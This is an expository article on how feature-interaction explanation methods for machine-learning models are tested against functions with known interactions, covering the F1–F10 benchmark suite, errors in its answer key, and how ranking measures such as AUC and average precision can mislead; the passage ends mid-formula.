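# Testing interaction explanations on functions with known interactions

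## What is a feature interaction, and why test explanations on known functions?

A feature interaction is a set of inputs whose joint effect on a function's output cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of those inputs. In practice, the effect of one feature (an input variable of a predictive model) depends on the value of another. In insurance pricing, for example, the effect of a vehicle's age on claims can vary across brands (Gao and Sun, 2026, *Beyond Interaction Scores*). Statisticians have tested for interactions since the 1920s. Interactions matter in machine learning because neural networks and ensembles of decision trees learn them without anyone specifying them, and an explanation that only ranks single features leaves them out.

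Interaction methods take a model and estimate how strongly pairs or larger sets of its features interact. The interactions in a real model aren't known in advance, so researchers can't check these estimates against them. They instead test the methods on formulas whose interactions they can work out by algebra, and on models trained on data generated from such formulas.

### Additive and non-additive functions

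Much of this work uses a definition given in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008). Two features, x₁ and x₂, interact in a function if the function cannot be written as the sum of two functions, one that ignores x₁ and one that ignores x₂.

The sum x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, but the product x₁·x₂ does, because raising x₁ by one unit adds x₂ to the output, so the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. For positive inputs, log(x₁·x₂) has no interaction because it equals log x₁ + log x₂. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the product with its logarithm to show this. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives a slightly harder example, log(x₁²·x₃) + x₂·x₃. Its only interacting pair is (x₂,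 x₃), although x₁ and x₃ are also multiplied together inside the logarithm.

Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the output. Many classifiers convert a score called a logit into a probability. Suppose the logit is 2x₁ + 2x₂, with each feature either 0 or 1. On the logit scale, the features don't interact. On the probability scale, switching on the first feature raises the output from 0.50 to 0.88, and switching on the second raises it only from 0.88 to 0.98, so the effect of each depends on the other. Researchers often work with the logit, but a user who thinks in probabilities may have different interactions in mind.

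Correlation is a relation among the inputs, whereas an interaction is a property of the function, and Sorokina and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Correlated features can contribute additively, and independent features can interact. Two features can also both be important without interacting, as in 5x₁ + 5x₂, yet Chen and colleagues argue that many existing scores pick out pairs of this kind.

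### Four corners

With two features that each take the values 0 and 1, the interaction is a short calculation:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The effect of switching on x₁ is f(1,1) − f(0,1) when x₂ is on and f(1,0) − f(0,0) when x₂ is off. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives f(1,1) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(0,0). If f is additive, meaning f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₂), then each of g(1), g(0), h(1) and h(0) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result is zero. A nonzero result therefore proves that x₁ and x₂ interact.

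| Function | Low and high value | Both low | Only x₁ high | Only x₂ high | Both high | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁·x₂ | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| log(x₁·x₂) | 1, 2 | 0 | log 2 | log 2 | log 4 | 0 |
| Exclusive or (exactly one is on) | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂) | −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

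The last two rows hold the same function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses it as its example of a non-additive function. Between 0 and 1 it equals a plain sum, and the interaction shows up only when the corners lie on both sides of the bend, so a zero at one set of corners does not rule out an interaction. Several methods compare the input they explain with a reference input, the baseline, and their results can depend on where that baseline lies.

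Features with more than two values need a larger table. Gao and Sun give an example with three rows for x₁ and two columns for x₂: (100, 120), (90, 110) and (70, 90). Moving from the left column to the right adds 20 in every row, so the table is additive. They then change the last 90 to 130, so the same move adds 60 in the bottom row. The interaction in each cell is its value minus its row mean and column mean, plus the overall mean. In the altered table, this gives +6.7 and −6.7 in each of the first two rows and −13.3 and +13.3 in the third. Changing one cell makes the interaction nonzero in all six because the extra 40 also raises the means of that cell's row, its column and the whole table.

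Those averages contain the main effects, the parts of the output that depend on one feature alone. How much of a function counts as main effect depends on the reference point. The product x₁·x₂ has no main effects when measured from (0,0), because switching on either feature alone leaves the output at 0. It has two when averaged over the four corners, because switching on either feature raises the mean output from 0 to one half.

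### Order

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it. Three features interact jointly if the function cannot be written as a sum of three functions that each leave out one of them. Sorokina and colleagues contrast x₁ raised to the power x₂ + x₃, which has a three-way interaction, with x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ + x₁·x₃, which has all three pairwise interactions but no three-way interaction. For three features, the corner calculation uses eight corners. It is the output with all three features on, minus the three outputs with two on, plus the three with one on, minus the output with none on. The result is 1 for x₁·x₂·x₃ and 3 − 3 + 0 − 0 = 0 for the sum of three products.

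Three features can interact in every pair without having a three-way interaction, but a three-way interaction requires all three pairs to interact. If x₁ and x₂ did not interact, the function would be a sum of one part without x₁ and one part without x₂. Adding a third part, without x₃, that is zero everywhere gives the function the form that rules out a three-way interaction. The same argument works for the other two pairs and for any higher order. Sorokina and colleagues credit this observation to the statistician Giles Hooker and use it to reduce the number of tests, testing a triple only after finding interactions in all three of its pairs. This matters because ten features already form 45 pairs and 1,013 sets of two or more.

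If a test scores only pairs, its answer key includes every pair within a larger interaction. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) gives the example x₁·x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which has one pairwise interaction, (x₁, x₂), and one three-way interaction, (x₂, x₃, x₄). A pairs-only test splits the three-way interaction into (x₂, x₃), (x₂, x₄) and (x₃, x₄), so the key lists four of the six possible pairs as true interactions.

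### The methods

The older methods start from data. Two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) fits a model with main effects and pair terms, then tests each pair term for significance. Sorokina and colleagues' method, Additive Groves, trains an ensemble of regression trees twice, once without restrictions and once with no tree allowed to use both features of a pair. The pair's score is the accuracy lost under the restriction.

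H-squared works on any model that returns predictions. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, set two features to chosen values, average the model's output over the rest of the data, and ask what share of the variation in this averaged surface the two single-feature averages fail to account for:

H²ⱼₖ = Σ [Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ]² / Σ Fⱼₖ²

Here Fⱼₖ is the averaged joint effect, Fⱼ and Fₖ are the averaged single effects, all three have mean zero, and the sums run over the data. For x₁·x₂ with the four corners equally common, H-squared is one third, and the main effects account for the other two thirds of the joint effect's variance.

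Neural Interaction Detection (NID), from Tsang, Cheng and Liu, needs access to a network's weights. It gives a set of features a high score when all of them have large weights into the same unit of the first hidden layer and the paths from that unit to the output also have large weights.

ANOVA, Additive Groves, H-squared and NID all describe behaviour across a whole dataset, while other methods explain one prediction at a time. *Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) calls the first kind of explanation context-free and the second context-dependent. Integrated Hessians, from *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020), accumulates the model's mixed second derivative for two features along a path from a baseline to the input. A Shapley interaction index, which comes from cooperative game theory, is a weighted average of a pair's four-corner difference over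 every choice of which other features are present. The original index dates from 1999, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) lists several successors, including Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, that also divide the whole prediction among the interactions. Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, averages the squared four-corner difference over only two settings, one with all other features at the input's values and one with all of them at the baseline. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger sets.

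The two settings can give different results. In x₁·x₂·x₃, the four-corner difference for (x₁, x₂) is 1 when x₃ is 1 and 0 when x₃ is 0.

### Why real data offer no answer key

Nobody knows the formula behind real data, so when a method reports an interaction in such data, researchers can only look for a reason afterwards. Sorokina and colleagues describe their own practice in roughly these terms. Their best example comes from records of House Finch sightings in the north-eastern United States, where Additive Groves found that year and location interact. During the decade in question, an eye disease was spreading slowly through the finch population, which would change the effect of location over time. This explanation is convincing, but it came after the result, and a resourceful analyst might have found one for a spurious pair too. Researchers also cannot tell from the data which interactions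 the method missed.

A formula removes the difficulty, and statisticians were using formulas this way well before neural networks entered the picture. Hooker's 2004 test function has ten features, of which x₆ does nothing:

F(x) = π^(x₁x₂)·√(2x₃) − arcsin(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀)·√(x₇/x₈) − x₂·x₇

Algebra shows that 11 of the function's 45 feature pairs interact: three among x₁, x₂ and x₃, six among x₇ to x₁₀, and the pairs (x₃, x₅) and (x₂, x₇). When Sorokina and colleagues reused the function with 1,000 training points, Additive Groves scored five of these pairs far above its threshold and a sixth barely above it, with no false positives. It missed (x₃, x₅) and (x₇, x₁₀), and it never tested the three pairs with x₈ because a preliminary step had removed x₈ for having almost no influence. Lou and colleagues ran the function again with 10,000 points. ANOVA and Additive Groves ranked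 all 11 true pairs at the top, while FAST, the much faster screening method that Lou and colleagues proposed, ranked ten of them at the top but missed (x₈, x₁₀). Two features can therefore interact in the formula, but too weakly for a method to detect in the available data.

Friedman and Popescu built their own example with 100 features, 92 of which were noise. Using H-squared and its three-way version, they identified the formula's one three-feature interaction and its one separate two-feature interaction. They acknowledged that they had chosen a function with strong interactions among some features and none among others, and that functions in practice seldom have such a clear division.

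Neural network researchers adopted the practice. Tsang, Cheng and Liu tested NID on ten formulas, the F1–F10 suite, which Chen and colleagues reused in 2024 and Gao and Sun in November 2026. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on simulated data in which the label was a sum of 20 pair interactions. *ORACLE* (2025) also draws on the statistical tradition in its method, which fits ANOVA-style tables of main effects and pair effects to a trained network.

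### The formula, the fitted model and the real model

These experiments differ in what they check. In the simplest kind, the researcher gives the method the formula itself in place of a model, as Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu did with Archipelago. This involves no training or noise, so a wrong answer comes from the method or its settings, such as the baseline. Not every method can be tested this way. NID, for example, needs the weights of a trained network.

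More often, the researcher generates data from the formula, trains a model on the data and applies the explanation method to that model. The known interactions are those in the formula, but the model's interactions may differ. The model may fail to learn a weak interaction. It may also contain interactions that the formula lacks, which Friedman and Popescu point out can happen even when the model is highly accurate. When features are strongly correlated, a model can approximate a curved effect of one feature by combining it with the others. Tsang, Cheng and Liu add that an ordinary network can create spurious interactions out of main effects, and they tried to discourage this by giving each feature its own small network. According to Gao and Sun, a fitted model has some interaction between nearly every pair of features because it also fits noise.

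Scoring explanations against the known function can penalize a method for describing the network correctly. Suppose a network trained on data from x₁ + x₂ has learned a small product term. A method that reports an interaction between x₁ and x₂ gives a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes what the model computes, but it loses marks because the known function has no interaction. A method that misses the interaction gets full marks. This scoring suits a scientist looking for interactions in nature, but not someone auditing the network.

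When a model is trained on real data, researchers know neither the process that generated the data nor the interactions inside the model, so they rely on indirect evidence. For instance, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu compared Archipelago's output with human annotations of text and images. These annotations record what people expect to matter, but a network can reach the same predictions in a different way.

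## How are the test functions built, and are their answer keys right?

Most researchers who need a function with known interactions reuse an existing one, most often from the F1–F10 suite. The suite's answer key contains errors that depend on how the inputs are drawn.

### The F1–F10 suite

Tsang and colleagues designed the suite to mix pairwise and higher-order interactions of varying strength and shape, with some features taking part in several at once. F1 is Hooker's 2004 function. The other nine are sums of four to seven terms, made of products, exponentials, logarithms, absolute values and trigonometric functions. F8 is typical:

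F8(x) = x₁·x₂ + 2^(x₃+x₅+x₆) + 2^(x₃+x₄+x₅+x₇) + sin(x₇·sin(x₈+x₉)) + arccos(0.9·x₁₀)

The features x₃, x₅ and x₆ interact even though the exponents contain only sums, because 2^(x₃+x₅+x₆) equals 2^x₃ · 2^x₅ · 2^x₆. The last term contains only x₁₀, so x₁₀ has a main effect and no interactions. Such features are useful in a test because a method that does not separate importance from interaction will tend to pair them with other features.

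Tsang and colleagues drew every feature uniformly between −1 and 1, generated 30,000 points per function, and split them equally among training, validation and testing. F1 needs different ranges because it contains x₉/x₁₀ and the square root of x₇/x₈. Negative inputs can make the square root undefined, and denominators near zero can produce very large outputs. *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (2020), which reuses F1 to test a network designed for interpretability, gives the ranges as 0.6 to 1 for x₄, x₅, x₈ and x₁₀, and 0 to 1 for the other six features.

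The data always have at least ten features, but only F5, F7, F8 and F9 use all ten. F1 to F4 leave out x₆, F6 leaves out x₇, and F10 leaves out x₆, x₈ and x₁₀.

### From formula to answer key

In the answer key, a pair of features counts as a true interaction if both appear in the same non-additive term. A term with k features contributes k(k−1)/2 pairs, so a five-feature term contributes ten.

This rule never labels a pair false by mistake. If no term contains both features, every term leaves out at least one of them. Sorting the terms into two groups, one without the first feature and one without the second, gives the sum that the definition of "no interaction" requires. But the rule can label a pair true by mistake, because two features can share a non-additive term without interacting in it, and because a term may be non-additive for some inputs and additive for others.

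F5 shows both the method and the problem:

F5(x) = 1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + √exp(x₄+x₅) + |x₆+x₇| + x₈·x₉·x₁₀

No feature appears in more than one term, so each term can be checked separately with the four-corner calculation.

- In the first term, with x₃ at 0 and the other two features moving between 0 and 1, the result is 1/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1 = 1/3. The term treats its three features alike, so all three pairs interact.
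- The second term equals exp(x₄/2)·exp(x₅/2). Its corners give e − 2√e + 1, about 0.42, so (x₄, x₅) interacts.
- The third term depends on the range. With corners at −1 and 1, the result is 2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 4. With corners at 0 and 1, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The absolute value has no effect on positive numbers, so over the whole range from 0 to 1 the term is just x₆ + x₇.
- The last term is a product of three features and contributes three pairs.

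F5 therefore has eight true pairs out of 45 when the inputs run from −1 to 1, and seven when they run from 0 to 1.

### The DIAMOND variant

Chen and colleagues used the suite to test DIAMOND, their method for limiting the share of false pairs among those it reports. Their settings differ substantially from the original ones, although they describe them as following the originals. They added 20 features that have no effect on the output, which raises the number of candidate pairs from 45 to 435 and lowers the share made up by F5's eight labelled pairs from 18% to less than 2%. They also generated 20,000 points per function instead of 30,000, split them equally between training and testing, and repeated the procedure 20 times with different random seeds.

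Chen and colleagues drew all the features from 0 to 1 but kept the original formulas, which changed some of the functions. Nearly all the absolute values in the suite no longer have any effect. The exception is |x₁ − x₂| in F3 and F4, which still bends where the two features are equal. F1 contains x₉/x₁₀, which has no finite average if x₁₀ can come arbitrarily close to zero. They mention no separate ranges for F1, though their code may well include them.

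The answer key stayed the same when the inputs changed. It still splits higher-order terms into pairs and labels (x₆, x₇) in F5 as interacting.

### Auditing the key

Gao and Sun generated the functions with DIAMOND's code and measured how strong the labelled interactions are. For each labelled pair, they averaged the formula's output over the other features and subtracted the main effects. They then compared the size of the remainder with the standard deviation of the function's output.

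Of the 104 labelled pairs, 40 move the output by less than 2% of its spread. Of these, 38 come from splitting higher-order terms. The other two do not interact at all, because their terms are additive when all inputs lie between 0 and 1.

| Function | Features that share a non-additive term | Labelled pairs | Pairs above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | (1,2,3), (3,5), (2,7), (7,8,9,10) | 11 | 7 |
| F2 | (1,2,3), (3,5), (2,7), (7,8,9,10) | 11 | 7 |
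| F3 | (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5,7,8) | 9 | 9 |
| F4 | (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (1,4), (4,5,7,8) | 10 | 10 |
| F5 | (1,2,3), (4,5), (6,7), (8,9,10) | 8 | 7 |
| F6 | (1,2), (3,4), (5,6,8), (8,9,10) | 8 | 2 |
| F7 | (1,2), (3,4,6), (4,5,6,7,8), (7,9) | 14 | 3 |
| F8 | (1,2), (3,5,6), (3,4,5,7), (7,8,9) | 12 | 9 |
| F9 | (1,2,3,4,5), (5,6), (6,7,8), (9,10) | 15 | 4 |
| F10 | (1,2), (3,5,7), (4,5), (7,9) | 6 | 6 |
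| Total | | 104 | 64 |

The last column follows from another of Gao and Sun's results. When they applied their own method, LENS, to neural networks, it returned every pair above 2% and none below, so the number of pairs it returned for each function is the number above 2%.

F7 and F9 account for 22 of the 40 weak pairs, while F3, F4 and F10 have none. The suite also tests two-feature interactions less than it appears to, because only 23 of the 104 pairs come from a term with two features. The other 81 come from splitting larger terms into pairs.

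Gao and Sun do not name the two pairs that fail to interact, but the formulas leave only two candidates. One is (x₆, x₇) in F5. The other is in F7:

F7(x) = (arctan x₁ + arctan x₂)² + max(x₃·x₄ + x₆, 0) − 1/(1 + (x₄·x₅·x₆·x₇·x₈)²) + (|x₇|/(1 + |x₉|))⁵ + (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀)

The second term is a ReLU applied to x₃·x₄ + x₆. When the inputs run from −1 to 1, this sum is sometimes negative, and the ReLU then replaces it with zero. Whether a change in x₆ reaches the output depends on x₃ and x₄, so all three pairs interact. When the inputs run from 0 to 1, the sum is never negative and the term equals x₃·x₄ + x₆. The pair (x₃, x₄) still interacts through the product, but the label on (x₃, x₆) is wrong for these inputs because the two features don't interact in this term and no other non-additive term contains both.

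Gao and Sun's results for individual functions fit this reading. FAST, which returned long lists on the suite, recovered 88% of the labelled pairs in F5 and 93% in F7. Recovering 7 of 8 pairs in F5 and 13 of 14 in F7 would give those percentages.

The pair (x₄, x₆) also loses its interaction in the ReLU term, but it keeps its label because both features appear in F7's five-feature term. That term stays close to −1 for almost every input, because the square of a feature drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 averages 1/3, so (x₄·x₅·x₆·x₇·x₈)² averages (1/3)⁵, or about 0.004. The term matters only when all five features are near 1. If x₅, x₇ and x₈ are fixed at 1, the four-corner difference for x₄ and x₆ is 0.5. Averaged over those three features, the interaction has a standard deviation of roughly 0.003, which is around 0.2% of the standard deviation of F7's output (about 1.4). All ten pairs from this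 term fall below 2%, so of F7's 14 labelled pairs, three are strong enough to matter, ten are weak and one is an error.

The two additive pairs are mistakes at any threshold under the definition these researchers share. The other 38 pairs are faint but do interact, so calling them negligible is a judgement. Gao and Sun's 2% cutoff suits their method, LENS, because LENS is designed to report nothing below that same level. They also tried a 1% cutoff, and LENS kept a clear lead over DIAMOND. Still, some pairs lie very close to the 2% cutoff. The three pairs in F6's term cos(x₅ + x₆ − x₈) each come to about 1.9% of the spread by direct calculation, and it is hard to see why they should count for less than a pair at 2.1%.

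On this variant, a method can miss 40 of 104 pairs without missing any that moves the output by 2%. The share of true pairs found therefore depends partly on how a method treats effects that few users would care about.

### Ranges centred on zero

Returning to inputs between −1 and 1 corrects the two wrong labels but makes methods that average miss some real interactions. In F5's term x₈·x₉·x₁₀, x₈ and x₉ interact for any fixed nonzero value of x₁₀. A method that averages over x₁₀, as H-squared does, multiplies x₈·x₉ by the mean of x₁₀, which is 0 on this range and one half on the range from 0 to 1. Gao and Sun describe this cancellation as a limit of their own method, which also averages. Even with the exact formula for F5, an averaging method would therefore miss three of the eight true pairs, although the key is correct.

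A polynomial in *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* shows how far this can go. With inputs from −1 to 1, the function is:

f(x) = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₃·x₄ + 2x₄·x₅·x₆ + x₄³·x₇ + x₅·x₆·x₇ + x₇·x₈·x₉·x₁₀

Splitting the function's terms gives 13 true pairs. Only (x₃, x₄) and (x₄, x₇) remain after averaging, because every other pair is multiplied by at least one feature whose mean is zero. On such a function, a low score for an averaging method reflects the choice of inputs more than the quality of the interaction estimates.

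### Copying errors

The formulas also vary between publications. Chen and colleagues print F2 with a minus sign where Tsang and colleagues have a plus, which doesn't change the answer key. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reused the suite to test a method that detects interactions from the connections in a network, and its version of F10 has a more serious discrepancy. The paper numbers the features from zero but still prints the first term as sinh(x₁+x₂), which therefore joins the second and third features instead of the first and second. It also prints the last term as the secant of a sum, where the original has the secant of a product.

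The second change would matter a great deal, because the secant becomes infinite at π/2, about 1.57, which the sum of two features between −1 and 1 can reach but their product cannot. The printed formula is probably a misprint. Liu and colleagues state that their datasets are the same as the original ones, and they report that all their networks reached a mean squared error below 0.003 on test data, which would be very unlikely for a function with such spikes. But a researcher who rebuilt F10 from that table and kept the original key would have two wrong labels, because one pair marked true does not interact and one pair marked false does.

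### What makes a test function hard

A test with a correct answer key can still be uninformative if its function is so easy that every method succeeds or so hard that none does. Interaction order is one of the main influences on difficulty. Some pairs in F7 are faint because multiplying more features that lie between 0 and 1 makes the product smaller and spreads its effect over more pairs. Overlap between groups also makes interactions harder to find. Two of F7's groups share both x₄ and x₆, while F5's four groups have no features in common. Tsang and colleagues list x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃ + x₂·x₃ among the cases NID can get wrong when it searches for interactions of any order, since three linked pairs are easy to mistake for one three-way interaction.

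The F1–F10 formulas vary the order, overlap and strength of interactions all at once, so a poor score on F7 does not by itself show why a method did badly. *SAILS* (2026), which proposes a method for analysing interactions through a feature's local effects, uses a more controlled design. Its first setting has nine features, three of them irrelevant, and a formula in which x₁ interacts separately with each of five others. The second keeps the formula but makes the features correlated, so any drop in accuracy from the first setting can only come from the correlation. The third returns to uncorrelated features and adds x₁·x₂·x₃, and the fourth adds two more three-way terms, cos(π·x₁·x₂·x₄) and x₁²·x₅·x₆².

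Some researchers set the strength of the interactions directly. *A Unified and Fast Interpretable Model for Predictive Analytics* (2021) uses a program to assemble the test function from randomly chosen linear, quadratic and sine terms. In a "hard mode", the program adds two-feature terms and scales them until they explain 60% to 70% of the variance in the response. Random assembly also prevents anyone from tuning a method to ten fixed formulas.

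Strength relative to the main effects matters as well. *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes* (2026) includes this function, with inputs from 0 to 1:

f(x) = 15(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + sin(2πx₃) + sin(2πx₄)

The interaction accounts for about 61% of the function's variance, yet neither x₁ nor x₂ has a main effect, because x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 0.5 both average zero. A procedure that first discards features with no effect of their own would discard both and never test the strongest interaction in the data. Each feature in the two-feature products of F1–F10 has a main effect when the inputs run from 0 to 1, so the DIAMOND variant is easier for such procedures.

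The same experiment sets the noise variance equal to the variance of the function, so half of the variation in the response is random. That is far more noise than usual. Gao and Sun ran F1–F10 with no noise. In their own test function with three interactions, the noise variance is about one-eightieth of the signal's, and the 2021 generator's hard mode adds half a percent noise. Tsang and colleagues tested noise in a separate experiment, adding it to the features as well as the response. Results from nearly noiseless data are a poor guide to what a method will find in, say, medical records, where much of the outcome can't be predicted from the features.

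Irrelevant features make the search harder because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Gao and Sun's function with three interactions is 1.5x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄ + 0.75x₅·x₆ plus main effects of three other features. They embed it in datasets of 10, 30 and 50 features, which have 45, 435 and 1,225 candidate pairs, so the true pairs fall from one in 15 candidates to about one in 400. Dropping the three products gives a null design, which has main effects but no interactions, so every reported pair is an error.

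Correlated features complicate the labels. In another of Gao and Sun's designs, only one pair interacts, and each of its two features has a noisy copy with a correlation of 0.9. The copies do not appear in the formula, so the key marks the three pairs that involve them as false. But a model trained on these data can partly use a copy in place of the original, and the copy then interacts with the other feature inside the model.

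## How is recovery scored, and what can a high score hide?

An answer key divides pairs into true and false interactions, but most interaction methods only give each pair a score. Researchers have to choose how to compare those scores with the key, and the same output can do very well on one measure and very badly on another.

### Ranking AUC

The ranking AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores above a randomly chosen false pair. It equals the fraction of comparisons in which the true pair scores higher, counting ties as half, when every true pair is compared with every false pair. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

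With inputs from −1 to 1, F5 has 8 true pairs and 37 false ones, so there are 296 comparisons between a true pair and a false one. If seven true pairs rank first and the eighth ranks last, the eighth is below all 37 false pairs and the AUC is 259/296, or 0.875. With inputs from 0 to 1, there are 7 true pairs and 38 false ones, so ranking six true pairs first and the seventh last gives an AUC of 228/266, or 0.857.

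A false pair in first place lowers the AUC much less. In the first version of F5, a false pair ranks above all eight true pairs and the AUC is still 0.973, although a user who reads the ranking from the top sees an error immediately.

Wrong labels can also lower a perfect method's score. The DIAMOND variant of F5 labels (x₆, x₇) as an interacting pair, but the two variables don't interact. A perfect method gives this pair a score of zero, the same as every non-interacting pair, so its AUC is 0.94 instead of 1.

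Averaging over functions can also hide large differences on a single function. Tsang and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.92 for NID on F1–F10, both with an ordinary network and with one that gives each feature its own small network. On F6, however, the ordinary network scored 0.98 and the other 0.70. They also dropped the best and worst of ten trials on each function, so a bad failure in one run out of ten would not show in the reported score.

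### When true pairs are rare

Gao and Sun's design with three interactions among 50 features has 1,225 candidate pairs. Suppose a method ranks ten false pairs first and the three true pairs 11th, 12th and 13th. Each true pair then ranks below only 10 of the 1,222 false pairs.

| Measure | Question it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking AUC | How often does a true pair outrank a false one? | 0.992 |
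| Average precision | How free of false pairs is the list down to each true pair? | 0.16 |
| Precision at 3 | What share of the first three pairs is true? | 0 |
| Top-rank recall | What share of the true interactions comes before the first false one? | 0 |
| Recall in the top 15 | What share of the true pairs is among the first 15? | 1 |
| False discovery proportion, if the user reports 15 pairs | What share of the reported pairs is false? | 0.80 |
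| Power, if the user reports 15 pairs | What share of the true pairs does the user report? | 1 |

Average precision is the mean of the precision at each true pair, which is the share of pairs from the top of the list through that pair that are true. Here the true pairs rank 11th, 12th and 13th, so the shares are 1/11, 2/12 and 3/13.

If the first 13 places stay the same, the AUC is 0.977 with 30 features and 0.762 with ten. Nothing else in the table changes. Adding irrelevant features whose pairs rank low can therefore raise the AUC a great deal without improving the top of the list, which is the part people read.

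Recent tests do make true pairs this rare. *SCAN* (2026), which proposes a network for selecting higher-order interactions, reuses the formulas of F2, F8 and F9 but adds 40 noise features to the original ten, so only about 1% of the pairs are true.

Measurements of H-squared show the same problem. In 96 runs, Gao and Sun made 353,744 comparisons between a true and a false pair. Ranking by the size of the interaction alone got 99.4% right, and H-squared reversed 7.5% of those, which corresponds to a pooled AUC of about 0.92. Yet H-squared placed only 48% of the true pairs in the top 15 on average, and its average precision was 0.38. This gap arises because there are so many false pairs. F4 has 425 in this test, and 7.5% of 425 is about 32, more than enough to fill the top 15. In one run on F4, ten of the top 15 pairs consisted of two irrelevant features.

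This doesn't make average precision the better measure in general. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, is superior whenever positives are rare. The paper shows that this measure can give too much weight to improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent. Something similar could happen if a researcher pooled the pairs of F9, where 15 of 45 are true, with those of F10, where six are.

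Average precision also has no fixed chance level. A random ranking scores about 0.24 on the ten-feature version of F5 and about 0.008 when three of 1,225 pairs truly interact, so an average precision of 0.3 is poor in the first test and respectable in the second. Average precision is still a much better measure than AUC for someone who will read a short list from the top.

### Measures of the top of the list

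Precision at k is the share of the k top-ranked pairs that are true interactions. R-precision sets k to the number of true interactions, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Tsang and colleagues used R-precision in *Can I Trust You More?*, but each of their four test formulas had only one interaction, so the score depended only on whether the top-ranked item was correct. A method that always ranked the correct answer second would have scored 0.

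*How do features act in an individual prediction?* reports both AUC and precision at k, where k is again the number of true pairs. On a neural network, its proposed method had an AUC of 0.955 but a precision of only 0.856. A few small ranking errors near the top are enough to produce such a gap. The test functions have eight features and so 28 pairs. If a function has only one true pair and the method ranks it second, the AUC is 26/27, or 0.96, and the precision is zero.

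Recall in the top 15 is less strict, but how much less depends on the function. F9 has 15 true pairs, so a full score requires every pair in the top 15 to be true. F10 has only six, so a ranking can get a full score with nine false pairs in the top 15. Ten features form only 45 pairs, so a random ranking puts a third of the true pairs in the top 15 on average.

Top-rank recall is the strictest of these measures because one false interaction in first place reduces it to zero. Tsang, Cheng and Liu used it to compare NID with Additive Groves at different noise levels. It suits a scientist who will follow up candidates in order and must avoid false leads, but it doesn't count true interactions ranked below the first error.

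### Where to cut, and what to do when there is nothing to find

A ranking of interactions doesn't include a cutoff. Tsang, Cheng and Liu find one by adding the top-ranked interactions one at a time to an additive model until its validation error is as low as the full network's. Chen and colleagues attach an estimated false discovery rate to the ranking, so the user can choose a cutoff based on the share of false discoveries they will accept.

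A cutoff turns the output into a list, so researchers can compute its false discovery proportion and power. A list of five pairs that contains two of the three true ones has a false discovery proportion of 0.6 and a power of 0.67. Neither number means much alone. An empty list has a false discovery proportion of zero by convention, and one version of H-squared that Gao and Sun tested got that perfect score because it reported nothing in any of 440 runs.

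The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over repeated experiments, so it does not bound the errors in any one list. A method that returns 16 lists with no false discoveries and four lists with only false discoveries has an average of 0.2.

The same lists of pairs can give different values for power, depending on which pairs count and how the researcher averages. With a neural network, LENS found 64 of the 104 labelled pairs in F1–F10, a power of 0.62. Gao and Sun report 0.66 because they compute power for each function and then take the mean. If only pairs above their 2% threshold count, the power is 1.

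Most of these measures fail on a null design, because AUC, average precision, recall and power all need at least one true pair. A ranking method still puts some pair first, and no ranking measure penalises it for that. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* leaves its additive function out of the ranking averages and instead reports the largest score any pair receives, in standard deviations of the model's output. This is sensible for methods that return only scores.

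For methods that return lists, Gao and Sun report the share of runs that return at least one pair. On a null design, this equals the average false discovery proportion, since any nonempty list is entirely false. A run that returns one spurious pair counts the same as a run that returns 600, so the length of the list also matters.

### Size and sign

Ranking measures depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves the measures unchanged. Two of the formulas in *Can I Trust You More?* differ only in their interaction term, which is 10x₁·x₂ in one and x₁·x₂ in the other. R-precision can't show whether a method reports the first interaction as ten times stronger. Tsang and colleagues therefore scored interaction size separately, using the mean squared error between the reported and true interactions at 1,000 points near each input they explained.

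Sign is lost too. H-squared and NID never give negative scores, so x₁·x₂ and −x₁·x₂ look alike.

For a product of two independent features, algebra gives the exact interaction at a single prediction. Take the four-corner difference between the input and a reference row, and average it over all reference rows. For c·xᵢ·xⱼ the result is

c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ)

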